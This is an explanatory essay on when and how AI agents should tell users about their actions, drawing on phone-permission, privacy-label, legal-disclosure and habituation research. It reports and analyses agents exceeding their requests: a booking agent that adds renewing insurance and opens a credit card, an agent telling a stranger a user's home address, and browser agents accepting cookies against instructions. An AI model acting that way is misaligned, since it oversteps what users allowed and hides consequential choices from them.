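In *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022), Zhang, Feng and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users more than a year after the labels appeared. Most had never noticed one. Most already knew which app they wanted when they opened the store, and few thought about privacy then. When the researchers showed them the labels for two food-ordering apps, most found them useful and said they would look at labels in future. This was only a stated intention, given at the end of a long conversation about privacy.

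Every participant misread or was confused by at least one term. One took "Data Used to Track You" to mean tracking "where I go". Apple defines it as linking a person's data with data from other companies for targeted advertising, or sharing it with data brokers. A participant who had read the heading and been comfortable with it said, after learning this definition, that she was thinking of deleting one of the apps.

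Some of the confusion was reasonable. One app's label listed names and email addresses under "Data Not Linked to You", possibly because the developer made a mistake. Participants also complained that they could do nothing with the information. One called the label "really just informational" and wanted to turn off whatever the app didn't need.

Google introduced its own labels in 2022, and *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (Lin, Birrell and Juneja, 2023) compared them with Apple's in interviews with 12 Android and 12 iPhone users. The Android users found Google's division into data "collected" and data "shared" more intuitive than the iPhone users found Apple's categories. But most of the Android users missed important details because they didn't open the label's collapsed sections. Most were also surprised by what Google's definitions leave out. For example, a developer who passes data to a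 service provider doesn't have to list it as "shared", so people who read the word in its ordinary sense would get the wrong idea.

Many labels were also inaccurate. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Koch and colleagues, who monitored the data traffic of 1,687 iPhone apps and found that 16% sent data they hadn't declared. Xiao and colleagues, who also analysed the apps' code, found that 67% of 5,102 labels didn't match what the app did. The figures probably differ because the teams used different methods and counted different things as mismatches. Apple doesn't verify the labels, but most of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought it did.

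### Which failures carry over to agents

These studies describe four failures. Some people don't see the notice, some see it but don't read it, some read it but misjudge what it covers, and some understand it but have no real choice. A designer has to distinguish these failures because an agent's notices share some of them but can avoid others.

People most often miss information that they have to look for, such as privacy labels or permission settings. The permission settings were accurate and useful, but only two of the 20 people Shen and colleagues interviewed checked them regularly. When the others looked during the interview, several quickly found something unexpected, and five participants in all discovered permissions they hadn't known about.

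The same is likely to happen with an agent's action log. The closest equivalent on a phone is the App Privacy Report, which Apple released in 2021. It records which data and sensors apps have used and which internet domains they have contacted (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Transparency or Information Overload?*). A user with a question can look up the answer in a record like this, but in the flight-booking case the user has no reason to look. An approval prompt largely avoids the problem, since the agent can't continue until the user responds.

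Android showed its permission list to everyone who installed an app, but ten of the 24 people in the laboratory study knew about the list and skipped it without reading. Users might skip approval prompts too, and agents could make this more likely by asking more often. Participants in Cao and colleagues' study made an average of 21 permission decisions in 30 days. If the flight-booking agent asked before each of its 40 actions, the user would face almost twice as many decisions in a single booking.

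Users' misjudgments of a permission's scope carry over least to notices about single actions. A permission gives an app ongoing access, so someone who allows access to their calendar has to imagine everything the app might do with it, now and later. An agent's notice can specify one action and the thing it affects, for example "Delete 'Dentist, Tuesday 10:00' from your calendar?" A user can understand that question without knowing how the software divides up its powers. The low scores in the phone studies therefore probably underestimate how well people would understand such a notice.

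The scores apply much more directly to standing permissions for agents, such as "Allow Always" or a connected email account. Agents may even be harder to judge than apps, because an app's developer has usually decided in advance what the app will do with the contact list, while an agent can find new uses for its access during a task. Robb could have fully understood his permission to answer messages and still not have expected the agent to tell a stranger where he lived.

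Users can also misunderstand a notice about a single action, but usually they misunderstand the action's consequences. For example, "Open a credit card account to save $30?" makes the action clear but doesn't mention an annual fee or a credit check. A user who doesn't think of these may agree to something they would have refused.

Users can understand a permission request and still have no real choice. Anyone who objected to one item on Android's old permission list had to give up the whole app. Runtime permissions mostly solved this, although participants in the study by Cao and colleagues said, for a quarter of the permissions they granted, that the app wouldn't work otherwise. An agent can also leave the user without a choice. It may report an action that the user can no longer undo, such as sending the passport number. Or it may ask in time but offer only "Allow" and "Stop the task",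 so that refusing the insurance means losing the flight.

People use options between allowing and denying a request when they have them. For 24% of the permissions they granted, participants said they would have preferred to grant them temporarily. Android 10 let users limit location access to while the app was in use, and participants with Android 10 phones chose that limit for two thirds of the location permissions they granted. A button such as "Book without insurance" would give the agent's user a similar option.

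Phone users can learn about an app's permissions from other people, but this advantage doesn't extend to an agent's disclosures of its actions. Felt and colleagues suggest that the small minority who read and understand permissions could protect everyone else by writing reviews, and six of their 25 participants had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. This works because an app requests the same permissions from everyone. The flight-booking agent added the insurance for one user during one task, and nobody else will see the notice. Reviewers can warn people that a product tends to add things, but they can't check what it did for a particular person.

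### Does mandated disclosure fail in general?

These results fit the case that the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have made for years against mandated disclosure, meaning laws that try to improve people's decisions by requiring businesses to give them information. *The Failure of Mandated Discourse* (2011) attributes the failures of mandated disclosure to the politics behind such laws, the incentives of the businesses that have to comply, and people's limited ability to use the information. It also argues that mandated disclosure often harms the people it should help.

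Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a post about the book of the same name he wrote with Schneider, says that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, want policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and what kind would help, instead of adding another notice.

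Much of the phone evidence supports those who doubt that disclosure works. Google and Apple had good control over the wording, position and timing of their notices, which is more than most lawmakers have. Yet only two of 25 people made an informed refusal because of the install-time list, and 94% of people made at least one mistake on four questions about the dialogs that replaced it. Privacy labels followed more than a decade of design research, but most of the iPhone users interviewed had never noticed them. An inaccurate label that people believe Apple has checked could well be worse than no label.

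The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, a response to the book, accuses the two professors of overreaching and of ignoring many situations in which disclosure does seem to work. The phone evidence best fits a narrower version of this reply, that a short notice can work if it is tied to a decision the person is making at that moment. The iPhone's location dialog is the best example. In an earlier experiment by Kelley and colleagues, described by Zhang and colleagues, people who saw a short privacy label while choosing an app in a modified app store often took it into account. Apple's label, by contrast, sits far down the page of an app that people have usually already chosen.

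The location dialog shows that "cannot be fixed" is too strong, at least for a single, well-defined misunderstanding. But the dialog about phone calls was just as short and well timed, and three quarters of the people who saw it still didn't realise that they were giving away the phone's ID. A short, well-timed dialog doesn't help if its wording leaves out the important information. Even the successful dialogs were only shown to improve understanding, because none of these studies followed people long enough to find out whether better-informed users had fewer privacy problems.

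Ben-Shahar and Schneider aim their objection at lawmakers, but it is also useful to anyone who designs an agent, because a notice is rarely the only option. A developer could stop the agent from opening credit card accounts altogether, which would protect even users who never read anything. At the other extreme, Felt and colleagues advised Google to stop showing warnings for permissions that carry no clear risk, because people learn from these that all warnings are unimportant. Notices make most sense for actions that some users would want and others would refuse, such as adding insurance to a flight.

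## Deciding which actions are significant

A developer designing a notice for the flight-booking agent first has to decide which of the 40 actions in the log deserve one. An action is significant if the user would want to know about it because it could change what they decide or do. Similar legal concepts include materiality in advertising law and the duty of human agents, such as brokers, to keep a client informed.

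### Materiality and the duty to inform

The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines information as material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or their conduct regarding it. The agency regards materiality and injury as the same concept, because people lose something when not knowing the truth changes their choice. The FTC (2016) used the same test in a later policy statement.

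The FTC generally treats information about a product's cost, safety, purpose or effectiveness as material without demanding proof. For less obvious information, it may want evidence, such as a reliable consumer survey. Developers could similarly put some kinds of action on a fixed list of significant actions, beginning with anything that costs money, and ask users about the rest.

An omission misleads people if they need the missing information to avoid a false belief that they would otherwise reasonably hold, not merely if the information would have been useful. By this test, an agent that says only "Your flight is booked" misleads the user by leaving out the credit card, but not by leaving out the web pages it loaded, since nobody would assume it had booked the flight without loading any.

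Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, known as principals. It defines an agent as a person, so it applies to software only by analogy. Section 2020 of the California Civil Code requires agents to use "ordinary diligence" to keep the principal informed of their acts. It doesn't specify which acts, and a broker who reported every phone call would burden the principal.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of US legal principles, gives a more precise rule. It applies when an agent wants the principal's consent to something that would otherwise be disloyal, such as taking a benefit from the other party to a deal. The agent must disclose every material fact that they know, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, unless the principal has indicated that they already know the fact or don't wish to know it.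 This rule would closely fit the credit card case if the agent's developer earned a commission on each new account.

The consent must also concern either a specific act or a type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. Matt Robb consented to a type of act when he let Muse answer his Marketplace messages. In effect, he and Meta disagree about whether giving a buyer his home address was an act of that type.

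### What a reasonable user wants and what this user wants

The FTC judges an advertisement by how a consumer acting reasonably would respond to it. If the seller is addressing a particular group, such as children or people with a terminal illness, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group. A developer similarly has to start by considering a reasonable member of the product's expected audience, because the product needs default settings before anyone has used it. Suitable defaults for an agent that books holidays for retired people may differ from those for one that serves a company's travel department.

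Under another Restatement rule, which appears in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, agents must interpret instructions as they know the principal intends them. They rely on what a reasonable person would understand only if they do not know what the principal intends.

Suppose two people ask an agent for a flight under $400. One has told it that she is applying for a mortgage and mustn't take on new credit, so a new credit card is even more serious for her than for most people. The other has said he always wants travel insurance, so the insurance is part of his request, though he might still want to know that it renews.

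An agent that knows such things should use that knowledge, but adding items to its report is safer than removing them. A mistaken removal can hide a purchase, while an unnecessary item takes the user only a few seconds to read. For removal, the American Law Institute sensibly requires the principal to have indicated that they don't wish to know. Inferring a lack of interest from past clicks doesn't meet this condition.

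### Sorting actions by their consequences

Researchers have developed several schemes for sorting agents' actions by their effects on the user and other people. The most detailed is in *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop et al., 2025), by a team at Apple and the University of Washington. The team drafted a list of consequences that an action on a phone can have, then revised it in workshops with 12 specialists in AI and user interfaces. The final version has 10 categories, divided into 35 more specific ones. It covers effects on the user's money and privacy, effects on other people, and whether the user can easily check that the action worked. For example, if a command to turn off a garden watering system fails, the owner may not find out until the water bill arrives.

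The researchers began with three levels of reversibility and ended with five. Users can undo some actions in one step and others only in several. Some actions can be undone only before a deadline, as in messaging apps that let people retract a message for two minutes. Others get harder to reverse as time passes, such as an order that the buyer can cancel before it ships but must send back afterwards. The last level is for actions that users can't reverse without outside help. A separate category covers effects that remain after the user undoes an action. In the flight-booking case, the user could close the credit card account, but the application might stay on their credit record.

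To test the scheme, Zhang and colleagues had 15 people record actions in common apps that they would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. Annotators then rated 209 of these recordings. They considered 27% safe to automate, wanted to see a summary or confirm first for 49%, and would have insisted on doing the remaining 24% themselves. So about a quarter of the actions didn't seem to need the user's attention, even though people had picked all of them for their consequences.

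The first two annotators agreed on the overall level of impact 95% of the time, but on reversibility only 55.5% of the time. Agreement on impact may be high partly because they also rated many harmless browsing tasks from older datasets, which were easy cases. Whether a user can undo an action depends on the service's rules, how much time has passed and how much effort counts as too much. A developer would therefore do better to look up the cancellation terms of the services an agent uses most than to rely on anyone's impression.

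The researchers also tested five language models, and the best matched the human impact ratings in 58% of cases. One model rated clearing a calculator's empty history as a significant action, perhaps because it associated deletion with danger. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler rule, used in a Microsoft research prototype of an agent that works alongside its user. Developers mark each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The software asks the user to approve actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and lets the agent go ahead with those that never are, such as scrolling down a page. For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a separate language model judges whether the particular action needs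 approval.

This rule settles the clear cases without a model. However, the flight-booking agent probably bought the ticket, added the insurance, opened the credit card account and accepted the cookies by clicking buttons. The model that acts as judge would still have to tell these clicks apart, which is most of the difficult work.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, labels the tools an agent can call instead of its individual actions. Each tool gets labels of three sorts:

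- Action type: what the tool can do, such as read, create, delete, send or spend. A tool can have several of these labels.
- Data sensitivity: whether it handles health, identity, financial or location data, or personal messages.
- Externality: whether it affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world.

Labeling actions and data separately helps in cases like an agent reading a bank statement, where the action is mild but the data is sensitive.

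Three annotators independently labelled 120 tools. Their agreement was 0.88 for action type and 0.89 for the other two dimensions, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is far better than the 55.5% agreement for reversibility, which would be even lower if corrected for chance. But Yan's annotators had an easier job, because they only recorded what a tool could do according to its description, without considering what that would mean for a particular person.

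Yan then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, assign the labels. On 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the instructions, the model chose exactly the same action labels as the annotators for 69% and the right main action for 90%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model might do better on ordinary ones. On all 120 tools, simple keyword matching got the full set of action labels right for 43%, compared with 73% for the model.

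To test the effect of these errors, Yan simulated a user who forbids a whole category of action, such as spending. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When Yan sent uncertain cases to the user, the share of forbidden tools that could pass without review fell to 11%, while unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. Most of the dangerous errors remained because the classifier had assigned them high confidence. A product that used such labels to decide what to report would probably omit some purchases.

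The three schemes overlap but have different gaps.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Mozannar and colleagues | Yan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scheme sorts | Actions on a phone screen | Types of agent action | Tools |
| Money | Yes, as a change in the user's assets | Left to the judge | Yes |
| Other people | Yes | Left to the judge | Yes |
| Private data | Yes | Left to the judge | Yes |
| Undoing | Yes, with five levels | Yes, with three values | No separate label |
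| Departure from the request | No | Not in the preset values, but the user approves a plan first | No, Yan assesses it separately |

Labels on tools also can't capture the details of a single call. A calendar's delete function gets the same label whether the agent removes a medical appointment or last month's reminder. The labels don't show whether the user asked for the action, either. Yan points out that paying for an airport ride is part of the task if the user requested the ride, although some users would still want the agent to ask before spending the money. The same agent might spend a similar amount on travel insurance that nobody requested, and both payments would be labeled "spend".

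### What users weigh

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Participants decided whether it could share pieces of their data to complete tasks. For each piece, they could allow or refuse sharing once, or set a permanent rule.

Participants chose "always share" for 56% of the data in entertainment tasks, but only 36% in travel and 22% in finance. Within travel, they chose it for 44% of the data involving a calendar but only 18% involving cloud storage, where the assistant would fetch documents such as passport scans. They withheld passport information more than half the time, even though many tasks required it. A rule like "travel data is fine to share" would therefore miss many of these preferences.

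Participants were less good at recognising which data a task required. They shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. A claim such as "the airline requires your passport number" therefore has a large effect on whether people share the data, and an agent shouldn't make it without checking. Wu and colleagues mention that a faulty or malicious booking tool could ask for passport numbers on domestic flights, which often don't require them.

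The same study helps to show how well a developer can predict people's choices by imagining a reasonable user. The researchers built a system to predict participants' sharing decisions. Without any record of a person's earlier choices, it was right 67% of the time. Choices from just one to four earlier tasks raised this by about 11 percentage points, and the final system reached 85%. General patterns therefore predicted most decisions, and a little knowledge of the individual made the predictions much better. But the final system still misjudged about one decision in seven. It also predicted only whether people would share data, and someone may be happy for an agent to share their passport number and still want to be told that it did.

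People who use agents at work seem to care about more than the type of action. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 67% were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task, and 69% were less likely to approve deleting files. One interviewee relied on backups to make mistakes recoverable but still preferred to do any justified deletion personally. Almost everyone (98%) was comfortable with read-only access, although 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data.

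Some of the unwelcome surprises in the interviews came from actions the agent had permission to take. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. Another found that agents with full permission created extra files. The study concludes that users care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. The last concern suggests that an action can deserve a mention because it leaves little trace. For example, a user may never notice a deleted calendar entry, though they will eventually notice a charge on a bank statement.

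These are self-reports from people who mostly use agents to write software and may be more alert to risk than other users. A fifth of them said they approve requests by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. A developer who wants to learn what a particular user cares about should therefore be wary of treating past approvals as preferences.

### A choice the user never learns of

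Agents also make choices that users don't know exist. In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) studied how browser agents respond to dialogs that ask for permission to set cookies, small files that many websites use to track visitors. They gave agents ordinary tasks, such as checking the weather, on mock websites where a cookie dialog blocked the page. They ran 24,120 trials with six language models.

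Without instructions about privacy, the agents accepted the cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they answered the dialog. Accepting was usually the easiest way to continue the task. When the researchers told them to deny all cookies, they still accepted in 14.4% of such trials. Some of these dialogs had no button for declining, but agents sometimes accepted even when there was one. Models differed widely under the instruction to deny, with Claude Sonnet 4 accepting in 1.8% of trials and GPT-4o-mini in 46.7%. All six models are now fairly old, so the rates for current products may be quite different.

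The dialog's wording and layout also affected whether agents accepted. With no privacy instruction, agents accepted 92% of the time when the dialog had a neutral design but 25% when it had a "consequence banner". The website's designer therefore strongly influenced a choice that legally belongs to the user.

Anyone watching the browser would see the agent click on the cookie prompt, but a report about the weather wouldn't naturally mention cookies. The choice is also hard to reverse later because websites tend to make the setting difficult to find. According to Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices*, browser agents decide for themselves how to respond to common privacy prompts. The article also mentions an agent that saved profile data without telling its users and gave them no way to delete it.

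Choices like this are easy to overlook in an action log, which may record only that the agent clicked a button, not which alternatives it turned down. A designer deciding what to report should therefore look for pre-ticked boxes, default settings and offers that the agent accepted.

### A procedure for sorting actions

The legal tests, the taxonomies and the user studies suggest five questions to ask about each action:

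- Does it commit money or create an obligation? Free trials, renewals and new accounts count, and so does agreeing on a price with a buyer.
- Does it reach other people? It might send them a message, change something they share with the user, or affect what they think of the user.
- Does it expose private data? The recipient matters as well as the type of data.
- Is it hard to undo? The answer should take account of deadlines and of anything that remains afterwards.
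- Does it depart from the request? The agent may have done something extra, or done the right thing in a way the user didn't ask for.

One clear "yes" is enough to make an action significant, unless its effect is so small that hardly any user would act on it, such as the little information that every website visit reveals about the visitor. After that, anything the user has asked to hear about goes on the list, and anything they have asked not to hear about comes off.

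Developers can answer parts of the first four questions in advance by labelling tools, but the amount, recipient and content come from each call. The fifth question requires comparing the action with the user's request, which a language model probably has to do. In preparing an experiment with 113 participants, Yan had a model review 18 actions against the task. It flagged all seven that went beyond the task, along with three that didn't. A separate model is a better choice than the agent, which has already judged the action to be a good idea.

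When the answers leave room for doubt, the agent can decide by considering how easily the action can be undone, and for how long. Leaving the action out does little harm if the user could easily undo it months later, but the agent should report it if it will soon be impossible to undo.

The last step is to consider the actions together, because several small ones can add up to something significant. For example, four purchases of $5 may not matter individually to someone who would object to spending $20. Pieces of personal data can also reveal more together than separately. The FTC similarly judges advertisements by "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately".

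### Sorting the flight-booking case

The table applies the five questions to the six actions that weren't part of the search.

| Action | Money or obligation | Other people | Private data | Hard to undo | Departs from request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a ticket for $380 | Yes | No | Only what the booking needs | Depends on the fare | No | Significant |
| Added renewing insurance | Yes, every year | No | Little | Not if the user hears in time | Yes | Significant |
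| Gave the airline the passport number | No | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the route | Significant |
| Opened a credit card account | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Significant |
| Deleted a calendar entry | No | If the entry was shared | No | Depends on the calendar | Yes | Depends on the entry |
| Accepted cookies | No | No | Some | Somewhat | Not clearly | Borderline |

An action can be significant even when the user expects it. A user who expects an agent to buy a plane ticket still has to check the date, pay the bill and go to the right airport. If the agent says only "Your flight is booked", it discloses the purchase but leaves out the date, price and airport.

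The agent should tell the user about the insurance, because people disagree about whether they want it and the developer can't make that choice for them. In Yan's experiment, some participants had to decide whether to approve travel insurance for $12 that wasn't part of the task. Of those who reviewed every action, 12 of 34 approved it, as did 22 of 44 in a group for which a model screened actions first. The insurance in the flight-booking case also renews every year, which is a further reason to tell the user.

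Giving an airline the user's passport number is a significant action on any flight, because the user can't take the number back and people are unusually careful with this kind of data. If the flight is international, a few words would be enough to tell the user about it, since the airline normally needs the number and the user would probably expect the agent to provide it. On a domestic flight, the agent may have shared the number unnecessarily.

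**Signing up for the credit card** is the most significant of the six actions. It creates an obligation, sends personal and financial details to a lender, may affect the user's credit record, and is only loosely connected to the request. Some users would have welcomed the discount, but a developer could hardly assume that everyone would.

Whether deleting a calendar entry is significant depends on the entry's content rather than the type of action. A developer could require the agent to report deleting any entry that is in the future or includes other people. A stricter developer might require it to report every deletion, since the user didn't ask for any.

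Some facts become significant only when we look at the whole log. If the insurance costs $25, the user has spent $405, which is over the limit even though the ticket alone is under it. Each of the 34 search steps is trivial by itself, but if every page the agent loaded belonged to the same airline, a user hoping for the cheapest flight would want to know that the agent hadn't compared other airlines.

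Reasonable designers would disagree about whether the agent should report accepting cookies. One might leave it out because most people click through these dialogs themselves and would find the line irritating, and because it would distract from the line about the credit card. Another might include it because accepting lets companies track the user, the choice is awkward to reverse, and the user has no other way to find out what the agent chose. A single website matters little, but an agent that accepts tracking on hundreds of sites a year has in effect set the user's policy on privacy, which strengthens the case for including it.

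A third option is to ask about cookies once, when the user sets up the agent, and then report only the exceptions. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes a similar approach. Its agent would settle routine consent requests from the user's profile, pass unclear or risky ones to the user, and let the user review the reasoning behind its automatic decisions. This is only a proposal, and it depends on the agent following the profile, which the agents in the cookie experiments didn't always do. But it provides a clear test for the flight-booking case. If the user has told the agent to refuse cookies and it accepts them because the airline's site won't load otherwise, the action is no longer borderline, because it departs from an instruction.

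## Choosing when and how often to tell the user

Once a developer has worked out which of the flight-booking agent's actions are significant, they still have to decide when to tell the user about each one and how often to interrupt the user during a single booking.

The agent can ask before acting, show the action as it happens, or report it afterwards. A developer can also replace some notices with a safeguard, such as a spending limit, a delay in which the user can cancel, or a way to undo the action.

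| Option | What the user can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before | Refuse, or choose something else | Stops the task and uses up attention |
| Show during | Step in | Only works if the user is watching |
| Report after | Undo the action or limit the damage | Too late for anything irreversible |
| Spending limit | Cap the loss in advance | Covers only money, and lets purchases under the limit through |
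| Delay | Cancel before the action takes effect | Slows the task, and the user may miss it |
| Undo | Reverse the action | The user has to find out about the action first |

An approval prompt gives the user the most control, but prompts take time, and people read them less carefully as they see more of them. The developer therefore needs a way to decide which significant actions should trigger a prompt.

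### A rule for interrupting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft research program that helped people schedule meetings. LookOut read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. It chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low and acted when it was high. In between, it asked, because a needless question usually does less harm than an unwanted action.

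An agent in the middle of a task mostly has to choose between asking and going ahead. Let q be the chance that the user would decide otherwise, L the loss they avoid by hearing now, and c the cost of interrupting them. If the agent asks, the user pays c whatever the answer is. If it goes ahead, the user loses L with probability q, which is q × L on average. So the agent should interrupt if

q × L > c

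This is simpler than Horvitz's version, where each outcome has its own value, which depends on circumstances such as how deeply the user is concentrating on something else.

Suppose 30% of users would refuse the insurance, and a user who never heard about it would lose $120 before noticing, or nearly five years of premiums at $25 a year. Then q × L = 0.3 × $120 = $36. If an interruption costs the user $2 in time and annoyance, the agent should ask. For the cookies, suppose 2% of users would choose differently from the agent and would lose $1. Then q × L = 0.02 × $1 = $0.02, far less than the $2 it costs to ask.

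These numbers are invented, but they don't need to be accurate, because neither decision would change even if the insurance estimate were ten times too high and the cookie estimate fifty times too low. Developers can also replace some guesses with data. In Yan's experiment, 22 of the 34 people who reviewed every action refused a $12 travel insurance policy, so the 30% estimate may well be too low.

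L is easier to get wrong, because it covers only the harm that the user avoids by hearing now instead of later, not all the harm the action could do. Suppose the agent's final message will mention the insurance prominently, and the insurer gives full refunds for two weeks. A prompt then saves the user only the trouble of cancelling, which might be worth $5. Now q × L is $1.50, so the agent should leave the insurance for the final message. Sending the passport number is different because the user can't take it back, so a later report would avoid very little of the harm.

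An action can therefore be significant without justifying an interruption. Developers can apply the same rule to a line in the final message, which might take five cents' worth of the user's time to read. The insurance easily justifies that line, but the cookies, at two cents, don't quite.

### What phone users would have refused

To use the rule, a developer has to estimate how often people would refuse an action. Research on phone permissions gives some idea of what this depends on. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. The phones recorded each time an app used something that a permission protects. This produced 27 million data points, or more than 100,000 per person per day, which is too many to ask people about individually.

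The phones also sometimes took a screenshot when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants some of these screenshots and asked whether they had expected the access and would have blocked it. Participants said they would have blocked over a third of the requests, and at least 80% of participants would have blocked at least one. Their answers depended on whether they worried about the privacy of that kind of data and whether they understood why the app needed it.

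One screenshot shows a game of Solitaire that a participant was playing while Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks in the background. Someone who agreed to Spotify's permissions when installing it could hardly have foreseen this. Similarly, Matt Robb chose "Allow Always" before he knew what his agent would write to buyers.

Wijesekera and colleagues wanted to reduce habituation, the decline in attention that comes from seeing similar notices repeatedly. Their long-term aim was to stop asking people about requests that are expected, reversible or of no concern to them. This aim fits the interruption rule well, because people rarely refuse what they expect (low q) and lose little by hearing late about something they can reverse (low L).

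Participants in this study judged the requests in hindsight, and refusing had no consequences for them. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) studied real decisions instead. For six weeks, 157 people used their own phones with an app installed that asked for their reasons just after they allowed or refused a permission. To avoid tiring them, the researchers asked about no more than three decisions a day.

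The participants refused only 16% of requests. They could give several reasons for each refusal, and the most common was that the app shouldn't need the permission (41%). Almost as often, they expected the app to work without it or knew they could grant it later. In 13% of refusals, they wanted the permission screen to go away. Bonné and colleagues conclude that the context of a runtime request seems to help people decide, since many participants considered whether the app needed the permission for what it was doing.

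Part of the gap between 16% and a third probably arises because what people say they would do differs from what they do when they want to use an app. Developers may need both the refusal rate at the moment of decision, which better predicts what a prompt will stop, and the rate in hindsight, which better predicts what people will wish they had known.

People can also regret what they allowed. Right after granting a permission, participants were comfortable with about 90% of their decisions. At the end of the six weeks, the researchers asked how they would feel about particular apps having certain kinds of access, such as seeing their pictures, without mentioning that the apps already had it. Participants were not at all comfortable with 29% of these cases. Some of the permissions dated from before the study, and the questions described the access more concretely than the original dialogs,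 so the passing of time explains only part of the difference. Still, an agent should make it easy for users to change their minds after giving approval.

### What people want an agent to show them

Some evidence about agents comes from a study at Apple. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, observed 20 people using what appeared to be an agent that operates a web browser. A researcher was actually carrying out their commands, which allowed the team to stage mistakes and risky situations. According to *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025), each 90-minute session consisted of six tasks, in which participants booked a holiday rental or shopped online. Some tasks were ambiguous, some went wrong, and some carried high risks.

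According to heise's *Apple Study*, participants wanted to see what the agent was doing but didn't want to micromanage it, since then they might as well do the task themselves. They wanted more control over purchases, account changes and messages to other people. When a choice was ambiguous, they preferred the agent to stop and ask, and they quickly lost trust if it silently made an assumption.

The interruption rule accounts for most of this. Purchases and messages can cause large losses, and when a choice is ambiguous, the agent is likely to pick something the user doesn't want. But participants also wanted more explanations and pauses on websites they didn't know, even when little was at risk. Perhaps they couldn't yet judge what might go wrong. A developer could allow for this by showing more on sites the user hasn't visited.

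Liang and colleagues distinguish users who watch the agent work from those who turn to something else. For a user who is watching, the agent can highlight the button it is about to press, which informs them without stopping the task. A user who is doing something else needs a notification when the agent has finished or is waiting for an answer. In the flight-booking case, a live display would be a poor place to mention the credit card, because the user probably isn't looking.

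These 20 people used the agent for one session. Someone who likes frequent pauses on the first day may find them tiresome after a month, and a study this short can't detect that.

### Why every prompt raises the cost of the next

The $2 in the example covers the user's time and annoyance, but each harmless prompt also gives the user more reason to expect that the next one will be harmless. Suppose the prompt about the credit card saves the average user $100 if they read it, and each needless prompt before it makes them two percentage points less likely to read it. Each needless prompt then costs another $2 in lost protection, which doubles c. Ten needless prompts would reduce the credit card prompt's value by $20.

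Programmers who use agents see many prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. The earlier post also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

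Users who approve nearly every prompt may still be reading them. If 97% of commands are safe and useful, a careful reader will approve 97% of them, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for routine commands. But when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, perhaps partly because a plan contains more to disagree with. Still, the rejections show that the same users will refuse when a question seems worth their attention, which is a good reason to ask fewer, larger questions.

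Anthropic also tested attention more directly by paying 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the user in the flight-booking case likewise had only a 5% chance of catching the insurance, the prompt would be worth 5% of $36, or $1.80, and would no longer justify its $2 cost.

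The drop may overstate the effect of repetition, since testers who approve everything without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to promote a feature that replaces the prompts. But even early in a session, they missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so repetition can't be the only reason people approve things they shouldn't.

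*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed people's decisions over a longer period, about seven months, as they reviewed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that someone reviews before the project adopts them. The data covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code.

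The approval rate rose less between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more likely to approve requests, while 28% became less likely. Even at the end, reviewers approved fewer than half of the requests, so most of them can't have been approving everything automatically.

Habituation is only one possible explanation. The agents received updates during the period and may have written better code, in which case approving more of it was reasonable. Reviewers may also have learned that an agent was reliable at certain kinds of work. The typical time between a request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so reviewers may also have had too much to do.

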